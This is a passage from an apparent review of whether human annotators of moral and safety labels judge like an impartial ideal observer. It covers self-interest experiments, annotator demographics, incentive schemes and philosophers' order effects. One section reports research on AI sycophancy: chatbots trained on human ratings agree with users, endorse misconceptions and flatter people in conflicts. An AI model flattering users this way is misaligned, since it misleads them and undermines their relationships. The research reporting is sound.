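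Other facts are missing because nobody recorded them, such as the salesperson's side of the story or the tone in which two friends swore at each other. A designer can let annotators answer that they don't know enough, but the Reddit votes suggest that few may do so unprompted. Warning them that something is missing may help. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* describes evidence that such warnings make people less likely to judge only by the information they are given. If the case is invented, like that of the two kidney patients, the designer can make up more facts, but annotators are then judging a different case.

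The experience of the people affected is the hardest thing to supply. A task can include the fact that Patient A has waited five years for a kidney, but an annotator who reads this may have little idea of what those years were like. Descriptions from patients would help, but they would still fall far short of the vivid awareness that Firth required. Annotators may also not think to ask about this experience. ClarifyDelphi was trained partly on questions that crowdworkers had written, and Pyatkin and colleagues noticed that its "why" questions were mostly about the motives of the person acting. Fewer of its questions were about how things looked to the person affected.

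## Experiments on self-interest and partiality

A judge who knows every fact can still favour one side, so Firth also required the ideal judge to be disinterested. Annotators may have a stake in the case, as a tenant does when she rates a chatbot's advice on evicting tenants. Whatever the case, they also have a stake in being paid and kept on. Researchers have studied the first kind of stake more thoroughly, by assigning it at random.

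### Two sides of one lawsuit

The best-known experiments use a real lawsuit from Texas, in which a motorcyclist sought $100,000 from the driver who hit him. Nobody else saw the collision. The driver had been drinking earlier that day, and the motorcyclist may have been partly to blame. Participants each take one side, read the same 27 pages of evidence, guess what a judge awarded, say what settlement would be fair and then negotiate.

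In the first of these experiments, published in 1993, researchers asked 80 undergraduates and 80 law students what settlement would be fair "from the vantage point of a neutral third party". Those on the motorcyclist's side still named a figure $17,709 higher, on average, than those on the driver's side. That gap was more than half of the $30,560 awarded by the "judge", an expert whom the researchers had asked to value the case.

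Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, then varied when people learned which side they were on. Some knew before they read the evidence, and others found out only after they had read it and given their estimates. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, explains that the timing should matter because it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards. Pairs who knew their sides from the start were less likely to settle. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and found a difference in the same direction, but it was so much smaller that their statistical analysis favoured no effect. They still count it as a successful replication. In their data, the weight people gave to each side's legal arguments accounted for the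 entire reduction in settlements from knowing one's side.

The fairness gap itself has held up better. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, gave the case to 468 students from twelve American law schools, who each acted as a lawyer for one side. Half also read a warning about biased estimates and listed the weaknesses in their own client's case.

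| Average gap between the two sides | No warning | Warning and list of weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted award | $8,172 | −$3,065 |
| Fair settlement | $16,351 | $15,684 |

Without the warning, *d* for the fairness gap was 0.49, close to the 0.53 of the 1993 experiment. But the researchers had raised all the sums by half to allow for inflation, so the gap fell from about 18% of the sum claimed to 11%. The warning removed the gap in predictions, as a similar one had largely done for the 98 business students in Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), *Creating Convergence*. It barely changed the gap in what students thought was fair. They could apparently work out what a neutral judge would say and still believe that their own client deserved better, which is discouraging for anyone collecting moral labels.

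These students had no financial stake in their answers about fairness. The only prizes were for predicting the award accurately, although the students expected to negotiate the case in class. Being assigned a side was enough to bias their answers. An annotator who identifies with one party to a dispute may therefore be partial without standing to gain anything.

Verrina (2025), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, repeated a well-known 2015 experiment on self-serving beliefs with a larger sample and did not find the effect; if anything, beliefs leaned the other way.

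### Going easy on a helpful wrongdoer

Annotators more often judge someone else's conduct than their own side of a dispute. Bocian and Wojciszke (2014), in *Self-Interest Bias in Moral Judgments of Others’ Actions*, tested whether people excuse a wrong that benefits them. In one experiment, a librarian was randomly assigned either to collect a student's fine for overdue books or to break the rules and waive it. A few minutes after the student left, a researcher posing as a surveyor asked the student to rate the university's staff, including how honest, fair and proper they were. Students whose fines had been waived gave the librarian an average of 6.22 out of 7, and those who had paid gave her 5.30. The difference was about one standard deviation, but only 40 students took part.

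To check whether people foresee the effect, Bocian and Wojciszke asked 44 other students to imagine the same encounter and predict their ratings. These students expected to rate the librarian at 5.07 if she waived the fine and 6.11 if she collected it, but students in the actual encounter rated her higher when she waived it. They probably didn't do so only because they thought waiving a fine was kind. The result also means that asking annotators whether a stake would affect their judgment may not help much, since they can sincerely say no even when it would.

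Larger experiments find a smaller version of the same bias. In *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025) told 688 people on Prolific that they would lose part of a £1 bonus because of typing mistakes. A fictitious "decider" would divide the losses between them and another worker who had made about half as many mistakes. Some participants lost 25p while the more careful worker lost 75p. Others lost 75p while the more careful worker lost 25p, which was fairer. Among participants who had read nothing about the bias, those who gained from the unfair division rated the decider's character at 4.35 out of 7, and those who lost from the fair one rated it at 3.88 (*d* = 0.30).

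In three further studies with 967, 644 and 628 participants, *d* was 0.14, 0.39 and 0.25. Effects of this size would move approval of an act from 50% to between 56% and 65%. In the last two studies, people only read about wrongdoers, such as a student who cheats in an exam, and imagined benefiting. An earlier study by Bocian and Wojciszke had found no special leniency when people imagined that they themselves benefited, but it had only 64 participants. The larger studies are more convincing and closer to annotation, where people see nearly all the cases on a screen.

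The bias shrank in larger samples, as the effect of disgust did, but it did not disappear. It also seems to have little to do with rushed judgment. Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *The self-interest bias in moral character judgment persists*, report six preregistered studies with 1,680 people in which time pressure and mental load did not consistently change it. If that is right, giving annotators longer deadlines would not make them more impartial. Choosing people who think of themselves as moral may not help either. In Bocian and Miazek (2026), *Individual differences in the self-interest bias in moral and justice judgments*, which covers 1,473 people, those who scored higher on a measure called Moral Self were *more* lenient when they benefited. Bocian co-wrote all these papers, so replications by people outside his group would strengthen the evidence.

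### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

A personal stake can also change what people want while barely changing their moral judgment. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six MTurk surveys, with 1,928 people in total, about self-driving cars that must either kill pedestrians or sacrifice their own passengers. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the third, 259 people imagined themselves in the car, some alone and others with another person, such as a relative. Those who imagined a family member on board rated the sacrifice lower, but their average rating stayed above the midpoint of the scale.

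Participants were more reluctant to buy such a car themselves. On a scale of 1 to 100, their median likelihood of buying one that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19, compared with 50 for one that would protect them. In another survey, people divided 100 points among different ways of programming the car. They gave the program that sacrificed the passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in their own. People also opposed making such cars compulsory.

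Bonnefon and colleagues describe this as a social dilemma, in which everyone would like others to make the sacrifice. For annotation, the main lesson is that answers depend on what the question asks. People largely ignored their own safety when asked which car is more moral, but not when asked which they would buy. Comparisons of chatbot replies often ask which reply is better, or simply which one the annotator prefers, so annotators can answer according to their own interests. For this reason, Boerstler and colleagues seem wise to have asked who *should* get the kidney.

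Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, came a little closer to real driving by having participants steer a virtual car between two lanes with different obstacles. In one condition, participants could sacrifice themselves. In general, they spared as many figures as possible. Because they knew they would not be hurt, the experiment cannot show what people do when their own lives are at risk.

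### Replies that agree with the annotator

People can be partial to an opinion as well as to their own financial interests. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train chatbots. They used a language model to describe how the two replies in each pair differed, for instance in whether they were truthful, friendly or well written. They then fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted people's choices. With the other features held constant, agreement with the user's stated beliefs was one of the best predictors.

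In this dataset the annotator was usually also the user, so she was choosing between a reply that agreed with her and one that did not. The finding is still a correlation, and replies that agree with the user may differ from others in ways that the list of features missed. The user is also sometimes right, and then agreeing with her is not a fault. To deal with this second problem, Sharma and colleagues showed people replies about common misconceptions. People sometimes preferred a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception to a correct one.

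Later work moves from factual questions to personal conflicts, where the user has a stake as well as an opinion. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the replies as higher in quality. A developer who used those ratings as labels would have favoured advice that made people less likely to apologise.

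In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it flatter users. The company later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

An annotator who reads a stranger's conversation has less reason to prefer replies that agree with the user. She may still prefer replies that match her own beliefs, which is harder to detect because datasets seldom record those beliefs.

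### Guessing the expected answer

An annotator who wants to be paid has a stake in giving the answer that the person checking her work will accept, even if she doesn't care about the case. Under the kidney studies' entry rules, a worker with exactly 50 submissions still qualifies after one rejection, since 49 out of 50 is 98%. A second rejection would exclude her from every study with that rule, costing her far more than the fee for one task.

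Bonuses for matching the majority create the same pressure openly. Suppose a task pays 20 cents, plus 10 cents if the worker's label matches the majority of three other annotators. She thinks a reply is harmful but expects each of the others to call it acceptable with probability 0.7. The chance that at least two of the three will do so is

3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.78

She earns 22.2 cents on average if she answers honestly and 27.8 cents, about a quarter more, if she writes "acceptable". If all annotators reason this way, a reply that 30% of them think is harmful will enter the dataset as unanimously acceptable.

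Economists have designed schemes to avoid this. The best known, Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" (2004), also asks people to predict how others will answer, and rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted:

score = log (actual share / predicted share)

If 30% of workers answer "harmful" when people had predicted 20%, "harmful" scores log(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, while "acceptable" scores log(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. People who honestly report a minority view can therefore score higher than the majority. The theory requires that people who hold a view expect it to be more common than others do, and that workers trust a formula few of them will understand.

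Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, compared many social and financial incentives among online workers analysing a website's content. Accuracy improved when workers had to think about how their peers would respond and had money depending on it, while most of the other incentives had weak effects. The improvement is encouraging for questions with a checkable answer, because careful people tend to converge on it. On a moral question, they may converge on whatever they expect others to say, and the experiment gives no reason to think that this is closer to an ideal judge's verdict.

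Paying for accuracy doesn't reliably remove partiality either. Stark and Milyavsky describe an experiment in which students played prosecutor or defence counsel and could earn 100 euros for predicting the court's ruling. The money did not reduce their bias towards their own side.

Employees of annotation companies also have a client to please. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, spent several weeks at two companies that label images. They found that the priorities of managers and clients shaped the labels far more than a focus on annotators' personal biases would suggest, and that annotators mostly took the categories imposed on them for granted. A client is entitled to ask for cars to be labelled in a certain way, but deferring to the client is harder to justify when the label is supposed to be the annotator's own moral judgment. GlobalLogic's accuracy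 target for moderators rewards the same deference.

### When annotators have something to lose

Annotators usually have no stake in the cases they judge. Nobody on Prolific gains if an imaginary Patient A gets a kidney, and few people have an interest in whether a stranger lied about a car. This is a common reply to concerns about self-interest, but it doesn't address the worry about pay, which applies to every item.

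Self-interest has less influence on opinions about public policy, though perhaps more than one would expect. In a 1991 review of research on political attitudes, Sears and Funk found that it usually had little influence unless the personal stakes were large and clear. Taxes were one exception, since homeowners who stood to save money were more likely to support property tax cuts. In *Public Attitudes Toward Immigration* (2014), Hainmueller and Hopkins concluded that fear for one's own income explained little of people's attitudes, and that concern about effects on the country as a whole mattered more. An annotator may well be partial about immigration, then, but her political outlook is a likelier cause than her own finances.

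AI replacing jobs is probably closer to taxes. An annotator might have to rate a chatbot's reply that a company is right to replace its customer-service staff with software. Annotators may be training systems that could replace them, and the programmers and journalists whom labelling firms now recruit also have careers to protect. The potential loss is personal and easy to see, which is when Sears and Funk would expect self-interest to matter. This is an inference from other topics, since none of the experiments above tested annotators on such an item. Some annotators may also lean the other way, because their pay depends on the growth of AI.

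How much a stake harms a dataset depends on how many annotators share it. In Stark and Milyavsky's experiment, students on the motorcyclist's side who had no warning thought $55,500 was fair, and those on the driver's side thought $39,100 was. A pool with equal numbers of each would average $47,300, and the opposing biases would largely cancel out, but a pool entirely on the motorcyclist's side would still average about $55,500. Random assignment balanced the two sides, but nobody balances an annotation workforce this way. For example, nearly everyone who labels through a platform has the same stake in a question about gig workers' rights.

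## Surveys of who the annotators are and how background shifts their labels

Averaging labels does not remove a bias that most annotators share, so it matters who the annotators are, but outsiders cannot find this out for most datasets. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for safety datasets that record both raters' countries and basic facts such as age and gender. Only eight of 1,062 candidates did. Six of the eight also record ethnicity, but the researchers' summary does not list political views for any of them. *Who and What?* (2026) lists annotators' traits in four datasets, two of which include politics. It is therefore hard to say whether the annotators who produce moral and safety labels lean left or right.

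### Who is in the pools

The largest collection of moral judgments comes from volunteers. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. About 2.3 million people made 39.61 million decisions. One country supplied 448,125 of these people, while the smallest of the 130 countries in the main comparison supplied 101. In an average that counts everyone equally, the largest group has more than 4,000 times the weight of the smallest. Four months after the launch, Awad and colleagues added an optional survey about age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. Only 492,921 people completed it, so the backgrounds of most visitors are unknown. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* reports verdicts on trolley cases from 70,000 visitors to the same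 site.

Later projects recruited more deliberately. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people from Prolific to talk to chatbots and rate the replies. They set quotas by region because Prolific's workers outside Britain and the United States are concentrated in Europe and North America. The participants were born in 75 countries, but the researchers say the sample still leans white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

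*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, with at least 500 from each of eight regions. About 47% were between 18 and 30, and 18% were 50 or over. The researchers aimed for at least 15% aged 50 or over in every region, but reached only 13% in Latin America and 10% in sub-Saharan Africa, since older people use recruitment platforms less.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a balanced pool. Its dataset, DIVE, has 637 raters in 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnic groups, but all the raters live in Britain or the United States.

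Annotator pools are skewed in different ways. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed labels that 725 people from 45 countries gave to possibly sexist tweets. Only 24% of those who labelled English tweets came from English-speaking countries. In one of the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues found, 97% of raters belong to a single cultural zone.

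### What the surveys found

In the Moral Machine data, people's strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Age, gender, education, income, politics and religion barely changed these preferences and never reversed one. Preferences differed more between countries, which fell into three broad clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, than in the other two.

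Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, then used a revised format to argue that people do not really want cars to favour some kinds of person over others. They attributed the apparent preference to forcing visitors to choose. If they are right, even a perfectly representative sample would have shared this bias, since every visitor saw the same kind of question.

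In PRISM, participants talked with real chatbots about topics they chose, including controversial ones, and scored up to four replies from different models. The rankings depended on who did the scoring. Of the 21 models, all now long out of date, one ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and another ranked seven places higher in Africa. Random groups of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so some of these shifts are probably due to chance.

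In a simulation on the American sample, Kirk and colleagues had groups of 100 people pick one model for everyone. Groups of white people picked models that suited the whole population, on average, at least as well as the models representative groups picked, but left non-white people worse off.

Each D3CODE participant rated how offensive 40 English comments were on a five-point scale, scored 0 to 4, and then answered a questionnaire about moral values. The average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries, 1.13 in Latin America, and 0.80 in both Oceania and the region covering China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. The highest and lowest regional averages differ by about 0.3 standard deviations. Half the participants also read a definition of extremely offensive language, which narrowed the regional differences but did not remove them.

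Participants could also answer that they did not understand a comment. Those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe gave this answer about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa. One would expect the opposite if the answer depended only on knowledge of English. Some people may have rated comments they had misread, or felt less free to admit confusion.

DIVE extended this work to pictures. Each rater saw about 50 images with the prompts that had produced them, and rated how harmful they found each image and how harmful others would find it. The probability that women gave higher scores than men for harm to themselves was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with white raters, and 0.503 for the youngest generation compared with the oldest. All three differences were statistically significant, though the last is tiny.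 For harm to others, the probabilities fell to 0.52, 0.53 and 0.502.

Small average gaps between groups can still change the label on particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and looked for images that one group would usually call unsafe and everyone else would usually call safe. Of 450 images that might show bias or stereotypes, South Asian, Latino and Black raters as groups would each usually flag 24 to 28 (about 6%) that raters outside the group would usually pass.

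#### Culture and demographics together

The earlier surveys mostly looked at culture or demographics separately. This leaves open whether, say, a difference between countries is really a difference in the ages of the people recruited there. Saakyan and colleagues reanalysed all eight datasets to separate the two. They started with a model in which

rating = overall average + rater's tendency + item's severity + error

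and then added demographics, cultural zone or both. If knowing a rater's background helps, the unexplained differences between raters shrink. The zones group countries by their answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll.

| Dataset | Reduction from demographics | Reduction from cultural zone | Further reduction from zone after demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 8.9% | 2.6% | None |
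| PRISM | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| D3CODE | 0.8% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| Average of all eight | 5.3% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

Cultural zone improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets even after the researchers controlled for demographics. DIVE was an exception, perhaps because its ethnic groups already capture much of what a rater's country of birth would add. Demographics did little in D3CODE, possibly because it does not record ethnicity. In one dataset, people from each culture rated their own set of images, and cultural zone gave a reduction of 18%. Without that dataset, the average reduction would be about 3%.

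Saakyan and colleagues also estimated how many items a culturally narrow pool would mislabel. They divided countries into four quadrants by whether their values are more traditional or secular and whether they emphasize survival or self-expression more. In most of the datasets, roughly 10% of items were probably unsafe according to people in exactly one quadrant. This share fell to about 3% under a stricter threshold.

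The 10% figure is best read as a rough upper estimate, because D3CODE and DIVE deliberately include many items that had divided earlier raters. The rule can also flag differences that arise by chance. If two quadrants each supply three raters, and all six are equally likely to answer "safe" or "unsafe", the rule would wrongly flag the item as culturally sensitive 22% of the time. Such false flags are less common when all four quadrants have enough raters.

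### How much background explains

The percentages in the table are shares of the differences *between raters*, which are only part of the variation in labels. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues attributed 39.5% of all variation in the D3CODE ratings to differences between individuals, 2.9% to country and 0.7% to region. The individual share is large partly because the items were divisive. The three shares add up to about 43%, so a 5.2% reduction from cultural zone is about 2% of all variation, and the reduction from age and gender is about a third of 1%.

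Davani and colleagues conclude that people's moral values matter far more than where they live. Participants who scored a point above their country's average on Care, a concern with avoiding harm to others, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The same difference on Purity, a concern with bodily and spiritual contamination, added 0.05 points. Country averages on these values had no significant effect.

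This is good evidence that people in the same country differ a lot, but weaker evidence that moral values are the reason. An effect of 0.14 on a five-point scale explains little of the 39.5%. The estimate for a country's average Care score was larger, at 0.27, but with only 21 countries it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In *D3CODE*, Davani and colleagues also sorted participants into six groups by their moral values. Members of one group agreed with each other much more than with outsiders, but in two other groups, members agreed with each other less than with outsiders. Grouping people by region gave more consistent results.

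A person's earlier labels may predict their later ones better than their demographics or values do. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes work from 2021 in which a few of a person's labels on highly controversial texts were enough to predict the rest better than a general model did. Past labels reflect everything that makes someone's answers distinctive, including strictness and a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. But they can predict a person's answers without explaining them, as with someone who always clicks the middle option.

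*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025), however, cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, reports that the effect of identity depends on the task and is more visible in labels for hate speech than in judgments of how similar two words are.

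Mohammadi and colleagues attribute 8% of the variance in the sexism labels to demographics, but this figure does not measure demographics. It is what remains after subtracting the variation due to tweets (about 79%), individual annotators (about 13%) and language, and it matches the fixed amount of random error that this type of model assumes. Neither gender nor age had a significant effect.

Annotators' politics may matter more than most of their other traits, at least for political material. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers posts about American elections, ideology had the strongest link with labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association was 0.27 for whether a post was speculation and 0.17 for whether it was hate speech. Squared, these figures mean ideology explained about 7% and 3% of the variation in labels. Republicans applied the hate-speech label more often than other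 groups, contrary to what stereotypes might suggest.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a strong effect. Rastogi and colleagues call demographics a "crucial proxy" for different viewpoints, and their simulated panels show why a developer should care. The largest gap they report between two groups is only 0.57 against a baseline of 0.5, but a small average difference can still decide close cases. Recent work, including *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026), has turned to the question of when background matters.

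#### From a group to a person

Xu and Jurgens warn against the ecological fallacy of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each of its members. In D3CODE, agreement among participants in North America was only 0.14, where 1 is perfect, and their agreement with everyone else was 0.11. A North American's rating therefore predicts another North American's only slightly better than it predicts the rating of someone from elsewhere.

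Two demographic traits can also shift an annotator's labels in opposite directions. In the sexism data, Black annotators had an estimated 5.5 times the odds of white annotators of calling a tweet sexist, while annotators in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of those in Europe. The model multiplies these ratios, so it gives a Black annotator in Africa about a third of the odds of a white annotator in Europe. Someone who recruited this annotator to represent "the Black perspective" would expect her to label more tweets sexist, but the model predicts fewer. These estimates rest on few people, and the one for Black annotators is especially uncertain.

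### Why a skewed pool is not necessarily a worse judge

Firth does not specify his ideal observer's age or nationality, and his condition of normality does not settle whose ordinary reactions should count. A pool of students from one city could give the ideal verdict on an easy case, such as the kidney patient with far more years to gain. Even a perfectly representative pool could share a bias. Moral Machine visitors tended to spare athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, and a more representative sample might well have done the same. Reweighting answers to match a census would correct the sample's demographics but would not remove a bias that most people share.

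When two groups disagree, one may be mistaken, one may know something the other does not, or they may hold different values that an ideal judge could accept. Survey averages look the same in each case. One comment in D3CODE says that the Catholic Church will take decades to "wise up". All five raters from countries with traditional, self-expressive values found it offensive, and none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. The first group may better understand how the remark would hurt a believer. If they are believers, they may also be partial, like the students assigned to one side of a lawsuit. Or the two groups may disagree about how much respect a church deserves.

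Other cases are less evenly balanced. A comment in another dataset congratulated Uganda on fighting "violent homosexuality" and grooming. Eleven of 15 raters from secular, self-expressive countries called it toxic, but only one of five did from secular countries that put more weight on survival. The comment treats gay people as dangerous because of who they are. Raters who didn't call it toxic may have missed the insinuation or shared the hostility, and neither would make them more like an impartial judge. The samples are far too small to show how common either reaction is in those countries.

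Knowledge is the most natural explanation for some of the differences in DIVE. Raters trained in safety policy had earlier passed many biased images that the diverse pool flagged. People who have lived with a stereotype may recognise it sooner. However, Rastogi and colleagues counted those passes as misses because they used the diverse pool's most common answer as the standard. They also had no demographic data on the policy raters, so they could not separate the effect of training from that of background.

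### Disagreement as information and as error

Researchers once treated disagreement mostly as noise around a single true label. Xu and Jurgens describe a shift towards "perspectivism", the view that disagreement records how different people see the same thing. The best argument for this view is that a majority vote can discard what a minority has noticed. Panels drawn mostly from other groups would have passed the biased images that South Asian, Latino and Black raters caught. Xu and Jurgens also cite evidence that members of a community label gang-related language differently from academics, who may not know what the words mean in that community.

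Annotators' reasons support this view too. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,372 comments from the DIVE raters. Several objected that a set of pictures resembling a police line-up contained only Black men. Anyone can check that reason, but a score alone would not show it. A few raters wrote a disproportionate share of the comments, though. A third left none, while 14% left more than 20 each.

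The argument for error starts with annotators' disagreement with themselves. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. As with the repeated kidney cases, an annotator who changes an answer without a new reason is not offering a second perspective. D3CODE participants rated all their comments in one short session, so the 39.5% attributed to individuals includes the effect of any mood or impatience that lasted through the session.

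Stable disagreement between annotators can also reflect error. Annotators' racial attitudes correlate with how toxic they find comments, including those in African American English. Prejudice against a dialect is consistent and predictable, and may be common in some groups, but it is still irrelevant to whether a comment is toxic. Davani and colleagues say that their work does not support treating any cultural group's labels as more "correct" than another's. This is a sensible caution against ranking whole cultures by their averages, but extending it to every label would mean treating prejudiced labels as no less correct than insightful ones.

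How much disagreement is error also depends on what raters are asked. DIVE raters who differ about how harmful *they* find an image can all be right, since each is reporting a personal reaction. When they say how harmful *others* would find it, they are making a prediction, which can be wrong. Whether the image *is* harmful is a third question, and the one most moral labels are meant to answer. One DIVE image, generated from a prompt for red paint, shows a sleeping man covered in what looks like blood. Most raters called it violent, but some pointed out that the prompt was for paint. The two groups may have agreed about violence and differed only on whether they were judging the picture alone or with its prompt.

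## Whether experts come closer: philosophers, specialist annotators and court judges

If crowdworkers judge hastily and without the facts, the obvious remedy is to hire experts. A moral philosopher may have spent years studying when it is right to kill one person to save five. A specialist in online abuse recognises insults that outsiders miss, and a parole judge has decided hundreds of times whether to release someone from prison. Such training and experience might provide the knowledge and care that crowdworkers lack, and perhaps some resistance to irrelevant factors.

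When psychologists show that the order or wording of cases sways ordinary people, some philosophers reply with the expertise defence, which says that trained philosophers would do better. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, distinguishes two versions of this claim. The first is that philosophers are masters, whose verdicts are far better than other people's on all kinds of cases. Chess masters are better in this way, since an international master rated 2400 loses to a club player rated 1800 in only about one game in 175. The second is that philosophers are merely immune, which means they share everyone else's understanding of right and wrong but resist irrelevant influences.

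Mastery is hard to check in ethics because no computer can calculate the right verdict the way a chess program can calculate the right move. Horvath therefore looks for a very large difference between the verdicts of philosophers and lay people as a minimum sign of mastery, and finds none in the few studies that compare them. This is weaker evidence against mastery than it seems, because a master and a novice should agree on an easy case, such as the kidney patient with far more years to gain. Immunity to irrelevant factors is easier to test, since researchers only need to expose both groups to the same factor.

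### Philosophers and the order of cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of moral cases to philosophers with graduate degrees, academics from other fields, and people without advanced degrees. One pair was the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem, and another contrasted snatching a life vest from a drowning person with failing to offer one. They were testing partly whether reading order changed people's judgments that the two cases in a pair were morally equal, since order has no bearing on whether they are.

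| Group | Rated switch and footbridge equal, switch first | Rated them equal, footbridge first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Other academics | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophy PhDs who work on ethics | 50% | 75% |

In the trolley problem, most people hold fairly steady views about pushing a man off a footbridge, but their views about flipping a switch to divert the trolley change more easily. They tend to judge flipping the switch more harshly if they have just condemned the push. This order effect was about as large in philosophers as in everyone else, and it was no smaller in the 91 philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics.

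The researchers then asked about the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. Of the philosophers who had read the switch case first, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who had read the footbridge case first. Non-philosophers showed no such shift. The philosophers seemed to have used their training to find a principle that fitted the verdicts the order of the cases had led them to. If so, an expert annotator's written reasons could make a label look better founded without making it more likely to be right.

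Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, ran a second, larger experiment under conditions meant to help philosophers judge well. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged the switch case and either the footbridge case or a variant in which a lever drops the man through a trapdoor. They then chose between a certain rescue and a gamble in two scenarios modelled on the disease problem. Half the participants were also told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case before answering.

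On a scale where 7 meant extremely bad, the average rating for diverting the trolley was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second (*d* = 0.62). The rating for pushing the man changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2 (*d* = 0.18). Philosophers and other academics did not differ detectably in how much the order affected them, although the sample was large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting even a small difference. Wording had a larger effect than order. In the first rescue scenario they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths and 32% when they mentioned lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

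The forced delay doubled the median time people spent on the first trolley case, from 49 seconds to 98. It also changed their judgments. Of those who had to reflect, 39% rated the two trolley cases as equal, compared with 54% of the rest. But the delay did not reduce the effect of order or wording. If an annotation company doubled its time limits, its labels might likewise change without becoming less sensitive to the order of items.

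The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would give the philosophers a relevant reason to prefer the certain option in that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results. People who know the disease problem should realise that the numbers are exact and so show a smaller effect, but those who reported knowing about it were just as susceptible.

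The 2015 experiment did not reproduce the shift in philosophers' principles. About 60% endorsed the doctrine of double effect whichever case they had read first. Their views on a second principle, about harming someone face to face, depended on whether they had read about the push or the trapdoor. There is therefore strong evidence that order and wording sway philosophers' verdicts, but only mixed evidence that philosophers then adjust their principles to fit those verdicts.

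### Why didn't the philosophers just remember?

In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini finds it odd that the order of the cases had any effect on philosophers who had taught the trolley problem for years, because they could have repeated their usual answer. Some participants may have exaggerated their qualifications or skimmed the text. Others may never have settled on a view, or may hold one that changes from one occasion to the next. If either of the last two explanations is right, Rini argues, the experiments recorded guesses about cases that these philosophers would not have relied on in their own work.

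Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed parts of the 2015 experiment to meet this objection. About 77% of the philosophers said they already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, and 40% said they had a stable opinion on them. Neither group was less affected by the order of the cases. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the two trolley cases as equal ranged from 26% to 56% depending on the order, against 42% to 52% among the remaining philosophers. This difference could be due to chance, since the comparison included only 99 specialists and was one of many, but it doesn't support the expectation that specialists would do best. Rini later replied that people may not mean much by "stable" when they tick a box in a survey. That is a fair point, but a company hiring ethicists would have little besides such self-reports to judge whether their opinions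 are stable.

Rini also points out that order changed the answers of only a minority of philosophers. But her figures are minimums, for the same reason that Demaree-Cotton's figures for lay people are.

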